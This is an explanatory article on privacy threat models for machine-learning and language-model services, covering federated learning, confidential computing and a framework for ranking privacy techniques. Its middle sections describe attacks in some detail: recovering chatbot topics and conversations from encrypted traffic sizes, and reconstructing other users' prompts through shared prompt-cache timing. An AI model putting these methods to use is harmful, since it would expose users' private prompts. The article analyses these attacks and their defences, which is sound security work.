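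In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of its AI workloads would run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple described this as the first extension of Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Titan helps verify the machine and its startup process, while TDX and the GPUs protect data in use. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host software, which outsiders can inspect.

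The arrangement divides the work among more companies. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for their chips, Apple sets the privacy requirements, and Google runs the data centre. No single company controls everything, but the AI service has more insiders than before. The processors also use a technology that TEE.fail broke in October 2025 and DDRop broke again three months after the announcement.

Apple writes that it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the protected virtual machine. It also kept non-targetability, the requirement behind target diffusion, for the servers at Google. If the design works as intended, a Google technician who tampers with one of those servers may read some requests but can't choose which users they come from.

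## Attackers who fit neither category

The generic threat model sorts attackers by whether they belong to the AI service chain and assumes that this determines what they can access. That works for a stranger with an account or an employee reading logs. It works less well for a phone owner who helps train the model, because they are outside the chain but hold a complete copy of the model. Someone on the same café wi-fi as a user has no access to the model but can watch the user's encrypted traffic.

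### People who hold the model

Researchers disagree about whether participants in federated learning are outsiders or insiders. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, discuss them under "external" attackers because they trust only the server in that part of their analysis. Lyu and colleagues count them as insiders. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) does too, at least after an attacker has compromised them.

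However we classify participants, they can change the model, which the generic outsider can't. Lyu and colleagues describe an attack that depends on this. Suppose a participant in the warning app has a screenshot of someone's draft and wants to know whether another phone is training on it. The participant sends an update that makes the model worse at classifying that draft. If another phone has the draft in its training data, that phone's next update will sharply reduce the error, and the participant will see the drop in the next version of the model. If no other phone has it, the error will probably shrink much less.

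Lyu and colleagues consider such attacks more practical among a few companies than among millions of phones, because the attacker usually has to take part in many rounds. One participant's change would also have little effect in a round with thousands of phones. An attacker could make up for this by using many fake phones, which Dang and colleagues list as an internal threat.

Central DP protects against participants as well as outsiders, but the two guarantees can differ. An attacker who sees only the finished model has less information than one who saw earlier versions, so the guarantee against the former should have a smaller ε. When Kairouz and colleagues wrote their survey, researchers had shown this only for a class of simpler training problems, and it was unclear whether the result also held for neural networks.

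The provider could also try to hide the model from the phones that train it. Each phone could train inside a TEE, but many phones lack one that is powerful enough. Alternatively, the server could encrypt the model with its own key and let the phones compute on the encrypted version. This protects the model but exposes participants, because the server could decrypt any single phone's update unless something forces it to combine the updates first.

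After training, everyone with the app on their phone has the model. They can query it as often as they like without the provider noticing, and anyone with full control of their phone can read the model's parameters. In the survey experiments by Fredrikson and colleagues, that kind of access eliminated the attacker's wrong "yes" guesses. Encrypting the model on the phone wouldn't help much, because the phone must have the key to use the model.

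Running the model on phones therefore protects users' drafts from the provider but makes it easier for strangers to learn about the posts it was trained on, and a developer who looks only at the local privacy score would see an improvement.

### Observers on the network

A network observer, such as an internet provider or the owner of a wi-fi hotspot, can't read encrypted messages but can see their size and timing. The usual encryption for web traffic preserves size:

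size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

This matters most when a language model streams its answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready. If the constant is 100 bytes, the words "You may have diabetes" could produce messages of 103, 104, 105 and 109 bytes, counting the spaces. The observer subtracts 100 and gets the length of each word. Many sentences fit the pattern 3, 4, 5, 9, but a language model can pick out the plausible ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, Weiss and others used this method in 2024 to reconstruct 29% of responses in traffic from commercial assistants and infer the topic of 55%.

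Many services now send several tokens per message, which hides the length of each token. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, found that the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses still reveal the topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the target topic. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall, where guessing would give about 50%. Amazon's Nova models were the hardest to attack, at 71% to 78%.

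McDonald and Bar Or also estimate that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The experiment seems too small to support this. Suppose an observer monitors a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, and finds ten. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, the observer would get about 250 false alarms along with the ten correct detections. The attack clearly works, but it is less certain that it would work for mass surveillance.

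Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover whole conversations, including the user's prompt. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker signs up for the same application, asks it many questions, and records each conversation with its traffic pattern.
2. They record a victim's traffic and use a classifier to guess the topic.
3. They look up their own conversations on that topic with the most similar traffic.
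4. A language model uses these as examples to write a response that fits the victim's traffic.
5. A second model guesses the prompt that would have led to this response, and the attacker repeats the process to refine both.

On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. This standard is generous, because a reconstruction could meet it and still get the illness wrong. But the attacker needs no special access, so a colleague who uses the same application could carry out the attack.

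McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, grouping tokens and inserting extra messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. Some companies padded their own chatbots' traffic but not that of other companies' applications that used their models.

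The warning app would be easy to attack if it ran on a server and returned only the name of a category. "Medical" has seven letters and "financial" has nine, so the size of the reply reveals the category. An easy fix is to pad every reply to the same length. A TEE wouldn't solve this, because preventing the operator from reading the reply doesn't change its size.

### Customers who share a server

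Language-model providers save work by caching some of the intermediate calculations for each prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same words, the server reuses those calculations and answers sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can test a guess about how another's prompt began by sending the guess and timing the response.

In *Auditing prompt caching in language model APIs*, Gu, Li and others audited 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. Zhou and colleagues report that the audit detected caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache across users.

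The time difference can be large. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) measured how long four open models took to begin an answer on a server running llama.cpp, a widely used program for running such models. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, took 47 milliseconds when the start of the prompt was in the cache and 1,150 when it wasn't. The two cases remained perfectly distinguishable over a real internet connection, and in simulations with random network delays of around 100 milliseconds, though not with much longer delays. A busy commercial server would probably give less consistent times.

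An attacker who can test one token at a time needs far fewer guesses than one who must guess a whole sentence at once. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four tokens. Testing one token at a time takes at most 200,000 guesses, and far fewer if a language model suggests likely continuations. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called PromptPeek that reconstructs other users' prompts this way. In the warning app, every prompt might begin with the same instructions, followed by the draft. The app would add those instructions to the attacker's prompts too, so the attacker would only have to guess the draft.

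Giving each customer a separate cache stops the attack but loses much of the saving. The SafeKV system shares only the entries that a detector classifies as harmless, and it blocked over 94% of attacks on average. Its protection depends on the detector, which nobody has tested against attackers who try to fool it.

Zhou and colleagues found no study of whether a TEE that shares cached prompts between customers keeps those prompts private. The hardware might stop the operator from reading a prompt while another customer learns it from response times.

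### Other programs on the user's computer

Running a model on the user's own machine avoids exposing prompts to the provider, the network and other customers. But the machine also runs other programs, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested what those programs could learn. They put a unique random code in each prompt, ran the model, and searched for the code wherever another program might find it.

After a single request, the llama.cpp process still held 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in memory. The software had copied the text at several stages and released the memory without erasing it. After 12 users had taken turns on the same server, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. A modified version that erased some of the copies reduced the recoverable text from 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes, but prompts from 11 users remained. Moving part of the computation to a GPU didn't help, because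 the main processor still prepares the prompt.

By default, LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, also wrote prompts to a log file, where they remained for days. Turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no such files from Ollama, a similar program, and neither program sent prompts over the network during the tests.

The most serious flaw affected servers with several clients. If the operator lets llama.cpp save conversations to disk, a client with a valid key can load another client's conversation, because the server checks the key but not whose conversation it is. This worked in all 200 trials. When the researchers then asked the model to continue the conversation, it repeated the other client's secret in 126 of the 200 trials.

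Such servers aren't always private, either. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

In the generic model, a malicious program on the user's device counts as an outsider because it isn't part of the service chain, yet it might read drafts that the provider never receives. Phones separate apps more strictly than desktop computers do, so the warning app would be safer than these results suggest. The developer should still check what the app writes to its logs and how long it keeps drafts in memory.

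### Intruders and colluders

An outsider can also gain some of an insider's access by breaking in. Suppose an intruder enters the business systems of the warning app's provider through a supplier's software. They can read internal messages and a list of account holders, but not drafts, logs or model weights.

This intruder has more access than the generic outsider and much less than the generic insider. Even this limited access can help an attacker. The list of account holders contains no drafts, but someone with a stolen log could use it to find out whose drafts they are reading.

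Kairouz and colleagues include intruders by defining an attacker as anyone with full control of a machine, whether by design or by breaking in. They also recommend combining protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything. For example, a provider can run its part of an SMPC protocol inside a TEE, so an intruder who gets past the hardware protection still has to break the cryptography.

Attackers can also get in through the files a developer downloads. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that found 91 malicious models that ran hidden code when loaded. The file format affects this risk. Ibrahim and colleagues made more than 12 million attempts over 24 hours to compromise llama.cpp with malformed model files, and none succeeded.

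#### When attackers help each other

An outsider can get inside information without breaking in if an insider shares it. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict when two attackers gain by cooperating, which is to compare what the first attack produces with what the second needs. For example, membership inference works better with reference data that resembles the training data, so an attacker who can reconstruct training records can supply useful data to another who is attempting membership inference.

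The table gives one result, on image datasets, for each of five combinations that nobody had studied before. In the "proportion" attacks, the attacker tries to find out how much of the training data belongs to a certain group.

| First attack | Second attack | Measure of the second attack | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Copying the model through queries | Accuracy of the copy | 56.1% | 34.8% |
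| Copying the model through queries | Inferring a proportion | Correct guesses between 45% and 55% | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a proportion | Correct guesses between 50% and 90% | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a sensitive attribute | AUC | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 1.5% | 3.5% |

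Four of the combinations helped the second attacker, as Duddu and colleagues had predicted. Poisoning made the model harder to copy, which they had also predicted, but this result is difficult to interpret because the poisoned model was itself much less accurate. The gain for membership inference was small and shrank to 2.1% when the attacker relied more on reconstructed records, probably because the reconstructions contained errors.

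The last three rows concern the boundary between insiders and outsiders most directly. The first of these three attackers has white-box access, as a server in federated learning would, and passes records to someone who can only query the model. Sharing records this way could defeat any protection that relies on outsiders knowing little about the training data.

Central DP is more effective against membership inference, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows. It can't protect information an insider has already passed on, and it isn't designed to hide proportions across the whole dataset.

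Collusion matters less when the second attacker is already powerful. For example, a phone owner who has the warning app's model has no reason to buy a stolen copy.

### Finer ways to divide attackers

Three of the schemes in the literature make distinctions that the two-level model lacks. Kairouz and colleagues divide attackers by access point (device, server, engineers' models or deployed model), and Lyu and colleagues by whether they are insiders and whether they attack during training or afterwards. Zhou and colleagues define six classes for language-model services:

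- A query-only user sends prompts and reads the answers.
- A customisation user uploads data to fine-tune the provider's model.
- A content injector controls web pages, documents or emails that end up in someone else's prompt.
- A side-channel observer measures response times on a shared server or watches encrypted traffic.
- A provider or intermediary sees all prompts and outputs.
- A supply-chain attacker controls training data, model files or software that the provider uses.

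The table shows where each scheme would place the parties discussed above. A dash means that the scheme has no obvious place for them.

| Party | Two-level model | Kairouz and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in federated learning | Outsider | Participant's device | Insider, training phase | – |
| Phone owner with the finished model | Outsider | Deployed model | Outsider, after training | – |
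| Network observer | Outsider | – | Outsider, either phase | Side-channel observer |
| Customer on the same server | Outsider | – | Outsider, after training | Side-channel observer |
| Program on the user's computer | Outsider | Device, if it gains full control | – | – |
| Author of a malicious model file | Outsider, unless the provider hired them | Server, if it gains full control | – | Supply-chain attacker |

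The two-level model puts almost all of these attackers in the same category as a stranger with an account, although they have very different access. But it is easy to use, because a developer can give each technique two scores before knowing what the application will be, and a reader can understand the scores without a diagram. Zhou and colleagues pair their six classes with six security goals, which makes 36 combinations to consider, many of which make sense only for a particular service.

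The scheme from Kairouz and colleagues is the most useful of the three for federated learning because it specifies what an attacker can see at each point and whether they can interfere. Lyu and colleagues add the timing of the attack. Zhou and colleagues designed their six classes for commercial language models, so the classes cover side channels and suppliers but not a phone that helps train a model.

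#### Which attackers researchers study

Zhou and colleagues sorted 120 studies from 2020 to 2026 using their classes. Of these, 52 presented attacks, 18 were measurements or benchmarks, and 50 presented defences. Query-only users appeared in 65 studies. Four attack or measurement studies covered side-channel observers, and three of these demonstrated leaks in commercial systems. Only one defence addressed side-channel observers. Five studies concerned supply-chain attackers, and none of them presented a defence.

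The provider was the adversary in 20 of the 50 studies of defences but in only six of the 70 other studies. Researchers have therefore built many protections against providers without much evidence of what dishonest providers do. These counts depend on how Zhou and colleagues selected the studies, and they say their coverage of recent work is less complete. Still, the counts suggest that a developer who relies on published attacks will know much more about outsiders who send queries than about any other attacker in this section.

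### Who can put a protection in place

A technique that protects users from the provider is of little use if the provider alone can install it and has no reason to. Ten of the 20 defences against providers use cryptography or special hardware, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. A customer can't run an SMPC protocol with a server that doesn't support it, or turn on a TEE in someone else's data centre.

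Customers can adopt six of the 20 methods by themselves, and five of those change the prompt before sending it. Some replace sensitive words with similar ones at random, which gives a form of local differential privacy for each word. Others keep names and other sensitive details on the user's machine and add them back to the answer. These methods hide explicit identifiers better than they hide meaning. For example, if the app removes the author's name from a draft about chemotherapy, a reader can still tell that the draft is about cancer.

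The sixth, model equality testing, checks whether a provider is running the model it advertises, rather than hiding anything. It compares the service's answers with those of the original model. In mid-2024, its developers tested 31 services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. If a provider advertises a model trained with differential privacy but serves another one, the privacy guarantee doesn't apply to the model customers are using. Customers can run this test only if the original model is public.

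Customers can do similarly little about side channels, because the provider controls the cache and the padding. A customer who doesn't need to see the answer word by word could ask for it all at once, if the service allows this. A network observer would then see only the total size and time.

### How official guidance draws the line

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) classifies systems by whom people have to trust with their data. Its models of central and local DP correspond closely to global and local privacy, except that they describe where a system adds noise, not everything an attacker might see. For example, a system could follow the local model perfectly and still reveal who is using it through the size of its messages.

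European data protection law focuses on the attacker's means rather than their position. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

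This test can handle most attackers who fall between the two levels, because it depends on the cost, time and technology an attack requires. If the warning app's model is on every user's phone, the developer has to consider what a user with white-box access could extract. The result can also change as attacks get cheaper. However, the opinion concerns personal data in the model, so a network observer who learns the category of a new draft is a separate problem, one of service security.

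The EU's approach has since become more explicit about whose means of identifying people count. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not necessarily for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the General Data Protection Regulation. Under such a test, the same model could count as personal data for a developer who still has the training posts and as anonymous for a phone owner who doesn't.

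## Using the two levels to choose a technique

Löbner and colleagues built their generic threat model as part of a method for choosing between techniques. A developer using the method asks users what matters to them in a service, then works out which technique best fits their answers. Asking users whether they prefer homomorphic encryption or local DP wouldn't be useful, because few people know what either one is. Global and local privacy are two of the properties used to compare the techniques.

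### How the levels become scores

The framework has 14 technical characteristics, including accuracy, response time and where the computation happens. Global privacy is called "resilience against attacks", and a technique earns half a point for resisting model inversion and half for resisting membership inference. Local privacy is called "purpose and access limitation", and a technique earns a quarter of a point for each asset it protects from insiders: the data entity's data, the user's data, the model and the result.

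Users' preferences determine how much each characteristic counts. The preferences concern 15 criteria that users can judge for themselves, such as ease of use or worry about unauthorised access. The links between these criteria and the technical characteristics come from Löbner, Pape and Bracamonte (2023), in *User Acceptance Criteria for Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques*. Let uⱼ be the importance of criterion j, and let Fᵢⱼ be 1 if criterion j is linked to characteristic i and 0 if it isn't. The raw weight of characteristic i is

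cᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ uⱼ.

Dividing each raw weight by the sum of all of them gives weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If sᵢₜ is the score of technique t on characteristic i, its total is

eₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢₜ.

Suppose there were only two criteria, with importance 0.3 and 0.7. The first is linked to two characteristics and the second to only one of them. The characteristics then have raw weights of 1.0 and 0.3, which become 0.77 and 0.23 when divided by their total. Because a criterion's importance is counted once for each link, a criterion with many links influences the result more than an equally important criterion with one link.

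### The survey

To find out how important each criterion was, Löbner and colleagues surveyed 55 people, 42 of them in their twenties. They wanted young participants because they expected young people to be active on social media. Thirty-three participants used social media daily, but only four posted daily.

Participants compared the criteria in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Such answers can contradict one another. For example, someone who rates speed as three times as important as fairness, and fairness as twice as important as ease of use, should rate speed as six times as important as ease of use. The researchers measured these contradictions with a consistency ratio and excluded answers with a ratio above 0.2, which left 31 to 33 participants for each of the four groups of criteria. A stricter limit of 0.1 would have left 18 to 21.

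Nobody surveyed the data entities. Their ranking uses the same participants' preferences, restricted to the characteristics that affect data entities.

### The ranking

The warning app was the test case, and five techniques reached the scoring stage. One of them, metric DP, is a variant designed for data such as text. Ordinary local DP has to make any two drafts hard to tell apart, even one about chemotherapy and one about football, and the noise this takes can destroy most of the meaning. Metric DP relaxes the guarantee in proportion to the distance d between two texts:

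P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P(M(x′) ∈ S).

The noise makes drafts with similar meanings hard to tell apart, but it doesn't hide large differences in meaning. For example, a reader of the noisy text might see that the draft is about an illness but be unable to tell which illness the author has.

| Technique | Global privacy score | Local privacy score | Total for users | Total for data entities |
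|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | 0 | 0 | 0.485 | 0.168 |
| Federated learning with local DP | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.523** | 0.407 |
| Metric DP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.427 |
| SMPC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.501 | 0.487 |
| HE | 1 | 1 | 0.502 | **0.528** |

Users' preferences favour federated learning with local DP, while those assigned to data entities favour HE. Löbner and colleagues do not say how a developer should weigh the two groups' preferences.

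TEEs were a sixth candidate but never received a score. The framework lets developers set hard requirements that exclude a technique. For the app, the researchers made it one requirement that raw drafts be stored only on the user's device, because survey participants clearly preferred local storage. A TEE on a central server needs the draft to be sent there, so it failed this requirement.

The same rule should arguably have excluded metric DP. Löbner and colleagues assume that a central party adds the noise. That party would then receive the original draft without even the hardware protection of a TEE.

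### How much the result depends on the scoring

The published scores and weights allow some simple recalculations. These are not Löbner and colleagues' own.

The two privacy characteristics carry about 13% of the total weight for users (4.4% for global privacy and 8.6% for local) and 31% for data entities. Because the weight for users is low, federated learning alone still reaches 0.485 for them, or 93% of the winning total, despite scoring zero on both levels. The 13% somewhat understates the role of privacy, since other characteristics also reflect it. For example, federated learning earns credit for computing on the phone. Even so, HE would win if the two privacy characteristics carried 17% of the weight and the others shrank in proportion.

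HE and SMPC also get the maximum score for resisting membership inference, although a paying customer can decrypt their own answers and run the attack on those. The table shows the users' ranking without that credit and after a second change, explained below.

| Scoring | Federated learning | With local DP | Metric DP | SMPC | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.485 | **0.523** | 0.511 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
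| No credit to SMPC and HE for membership inference | 0.485 | **0.523** | 0.511 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
| Full credit to SMPC and HE for robustness | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.570 | **0.571** |
| Both changes | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.548 | **0.550** |

In the second row, both cryptographic techniques fall below federated learning with no added protection. Customers can also attempt model inversion on their own answers, and removing the credit for model inversion as well would lower the totals to about 0.457 for SMPC and 0.458 for HE.

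The third row concerns technical robustness, which here means having countermeasures against people who corrupt the model with manipulated training data. HE and SMPC scored zero, mainly because Löbner and colleagues found little research on the subject and estimated that no countermeasures existed. Full credit would have added 0.069 points to each score, more than three times the winner's lead over HE. That would probably be too generous, but the order of the techniques depends on a guess about robustness, which has little to do with who can see the data.

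For data entities, HE still ranks first, at 0.475, without credit for membership inference. If it also loses credit for model inversion, it drops to 0.423 and metric DP leads with 0.427. The local privacy score also suits this group poorly, because federated learning with local DP gets half credit for protecting the users' drafts and the model, which doesn't help someone whose old posts trained the original model.

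The scores also don't depend on ε. Federated learning with local DP gets half a point for membership inference whether ε is 1 or 23. The value 23 comes from an experiment that Löbner and colleagues cite, in which an email classifier performed well at that setting. When ε is 23, differential privacy allows a single message to shift an attacker's odds by a factor of almost ten billion.

The preferences from the survey changed only the order of the bottom three techniques. With equal weights for all the scored characteristics, federated learning with local DP still comes first and metric DP second. The top two are very close, however, and moving just over one percentage point of weight from the location of the computation to avoiding aggregation (which the framework treats as a loss of information) would put metric DP first.

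Löbner and colleagues themselves report that small changes in users' preferences can have a huge effect on the result, and they want further studies. They also say that the scores within each characteristic are illustrative and reflect their own experience, and that the accuracy and speed figures come from studies with different set-ups. For example, SMPC gets a good mark for speed partly because a simple spam filter needed a fraction of a second, but the researchers would prefer to use BERT, which takes far longer under SMPC.

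They answer such objections by saying that the paper demonstrates a process, with the app as a worked example, and that the small number of participants is negligible for that purpose. This is a fair defence of the method, and a developer could rerun it with better numbers. But if the app is only an example, the ranking is not good evidence that users prefer local DP to encryption.

### Do people care which party is kept out?

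Other studies have asked more directly about the parties. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants a series of choices between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to keep reviewers out rose to $15.24.

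Human review concerns local privacy because the reviewers usually work for the provider or its contractors. These results suggest that people would care a good deal about protection from insiders, at least when the insider is a person reading their words. However, the amounts are hypothetical, and only 18% of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) offers similar evidence from a survey of people in the United States and Germany about augmented-reality devices that track the wearer's eyes. Participants were less concerned when data stayed on the device than when other people could see it. Their concern did not differ significantly between the device and the app's cloud for any kind of information except sexual preference. The questions weren't explicit that the data stayed on the device, so participants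 may have understood them differently. Still, the results cast some doubt on excluding TEEs because of where the data goes. A rule based on who can read the data might match people's concerns better.

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) compared central and local DP, the closest equivalents of the two levels. They asked 698 Americans to imagine sharing medical records with a non-profit organisation and described one of the two forms of protection. The organisation's employees, partner organisations, hackers and the police with a court order could see the exact records under central DP but not under local DP. Both protected the records from readers of published charts.

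The odds that someone would agree to share their data were 1.46 times as high under local DP as under central DP. If half of people would share under central DP, about 59% would share under local DP. But respondents understood local DP less well, and answered about 1.2 fewer of five questions correctly on who could see their data. A label that listed each party improved scores by roughly one answer. People may value local privacy but fail to recognise a system that provides it.

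Central DP can also protect data from some of an organization's own employees. *I need a better description* (2021) gives the example of Uber, which used central DP to protect people's information from its own data analysts. The system could treat these insiders like outsiders because someone else held the raw data.

#### When the protection isn't what worries people

Technical protection seems to have only a limited effect on whether people accept an analysis of their data. For *Comprehension from Chaos*, Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 people about four ways organisations might analyse personal data, first without cryptographic protection and then with it. Participants found three of the four more acceptable with protection. In the fourth, on census data, more people objected once the system restricted which questions could be asked, because they wanted to know who would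 set the restrictions. Across all four, the purpose of the analysis and people's consent mattered more than the technique.

*Perceptions and Practicalities for Private Machine Learning* (Kacsmar, 2023) also concludes that private computation makes data sharing more acceptable, but not unconditionally, and that the number of organisations involved affects people's views. That could be a disadvantage for SMPC, which often needs extra organisations to run the servers.

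*You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of TEEs on 966 people and found an even smaller effect. The better explanations improved understanding but barely changed willingness to use the technology. In the second of two surveys, 80% of those who had received information about TEEs said the TEE made them feel their data was safe, compared with 52% of those who hadn't. The information made no significant difference to how safe participants felt about the people handling the data. Some asked what would stop researchers with legitimate access from sharing it, and a TEE can't prevent that if the approved program gives researchers the data.

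The way researchers ask also affects the answer. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about using SMPC to check hiring software for discrimination. Participants put privacy protection near the top when they ranked the features of such a system directly, but when they chose between complete systems, benefits such as payment and the kind of fairness the check would promote counted for more. They also trusted research centres more than companies to do the monitoring.

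Löbner and colleagues used the direct kind of question, so their weights may describe what people consider important in principle better than what they would choose in an app store. The preference for research centres suggests that users would care who runs the second server in an SMPC system, a factor the framework doesn't include.

### Setting a minimum before adding up scores

In a weighted total, a good score on one characteristic makes up for a bad score on another. This is reasonable for speed and ease of use, but less so when a bad score means that the service doesn't work or that an attacker gets in.

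Löbner and colleagues call accuracy below 0.84 unacceptable and say that developers should drop a technique that misses this threshold. The study they rely on for metric DP reported an average accuracy of 75%, but they only gave metric DP a zero for accuracy and kept it in the ranking, where it came second for users. They also call response times over ten seconds unacceptable but penalize them in a similar way, and response time carries just 3% of the users' weight.

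Some interview answers are also evidence against trading privacy for other benefits. When Kacsmar and colleagues described leaks that would occur only with some probability, many participants rejected them whatever the percentage. Only three named a level at which their view would change: 50%, 25%, and 1–2%. Kacsmar also reports that people struggled with protections that weren't 100% guaranteed. No developer can promise certainty, and every form of differential privacy allows some leakage. But people who reject leaks at any probability want a limit on the risk, and a high score for convenience wouldn't change their minds.

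Sebastian Pape, who helped write the framework, later co-wrote *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to choose privacy techniques for connected cars by starting from requirements. The developer first describes the use case and establishes which parties trust one another. This trust model determines which principles of EU data protection law are most relevant, and the developer uses those principles to shortlist techniques. The developer then checks how mature each technique is, and only at the end weighs privacy against usefulness and efficiency.

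That method doesn't set numerical minimums, but a developer can add them. Suppose the warning app has three requirements: insiders must not learn what is in a draft, customers must not be able to tell whether a post was in the training data, and accuracy must reach 0.85. The first two columns below are based on the evidence from earlier sections, and the third uses Löbner and colleagues' estimates.

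| Technique | Hides drafts from insiders | Hides membership from customers | Accurate enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | No, updates can leak | No | Yes |
| Federated learning with local DP | Only at a small ε | Only for users' drafts, at a small ε | Yes, but perhaps not at a small ε |
| Metric DP | Partly, the topic may remain visible | Only at a small ε | No |
| SMPC | Yes, if the servers don't collude | No | Yes |
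| HE | Yes | No | Yes |

No technique clearly meets all three requirements. A weighted ranking doesn't show this because it always puts some technique first. By checking against the minimums, the developer can see the need to look for a combination, such as HE for the queries and a model trained with central DP, if that model is still accurate enough. In one of their own cases, setting car insurance premiums from driving behaviour, Pape and colleagues combined federated learning with local DP and HE. The only combination in Löbner and colleagues' ranking was federated learning with local DP.

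Minimums can also go wrong, because a strict one excludes techniques that barely miss it and a badly chosen one can exclude a good technique. The rule about local storage removed TEEs from the comparison regardless of which insiders could read the drafts, though TEEs may be the most practical option for a provider worried mainly about remote administrators. It is safer to state each minimum in terms of a particular attacker and what that attacker must not learn, and to give a value for ε wherever the protection depends on noise.

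The survey method is still useful for choosing between the options that pass. Users can say whether they would rather wait several seconds for an encrypted check or give up phone storage for a model that gives immediate results, even though they can't judge whether ε = 2 is safe.
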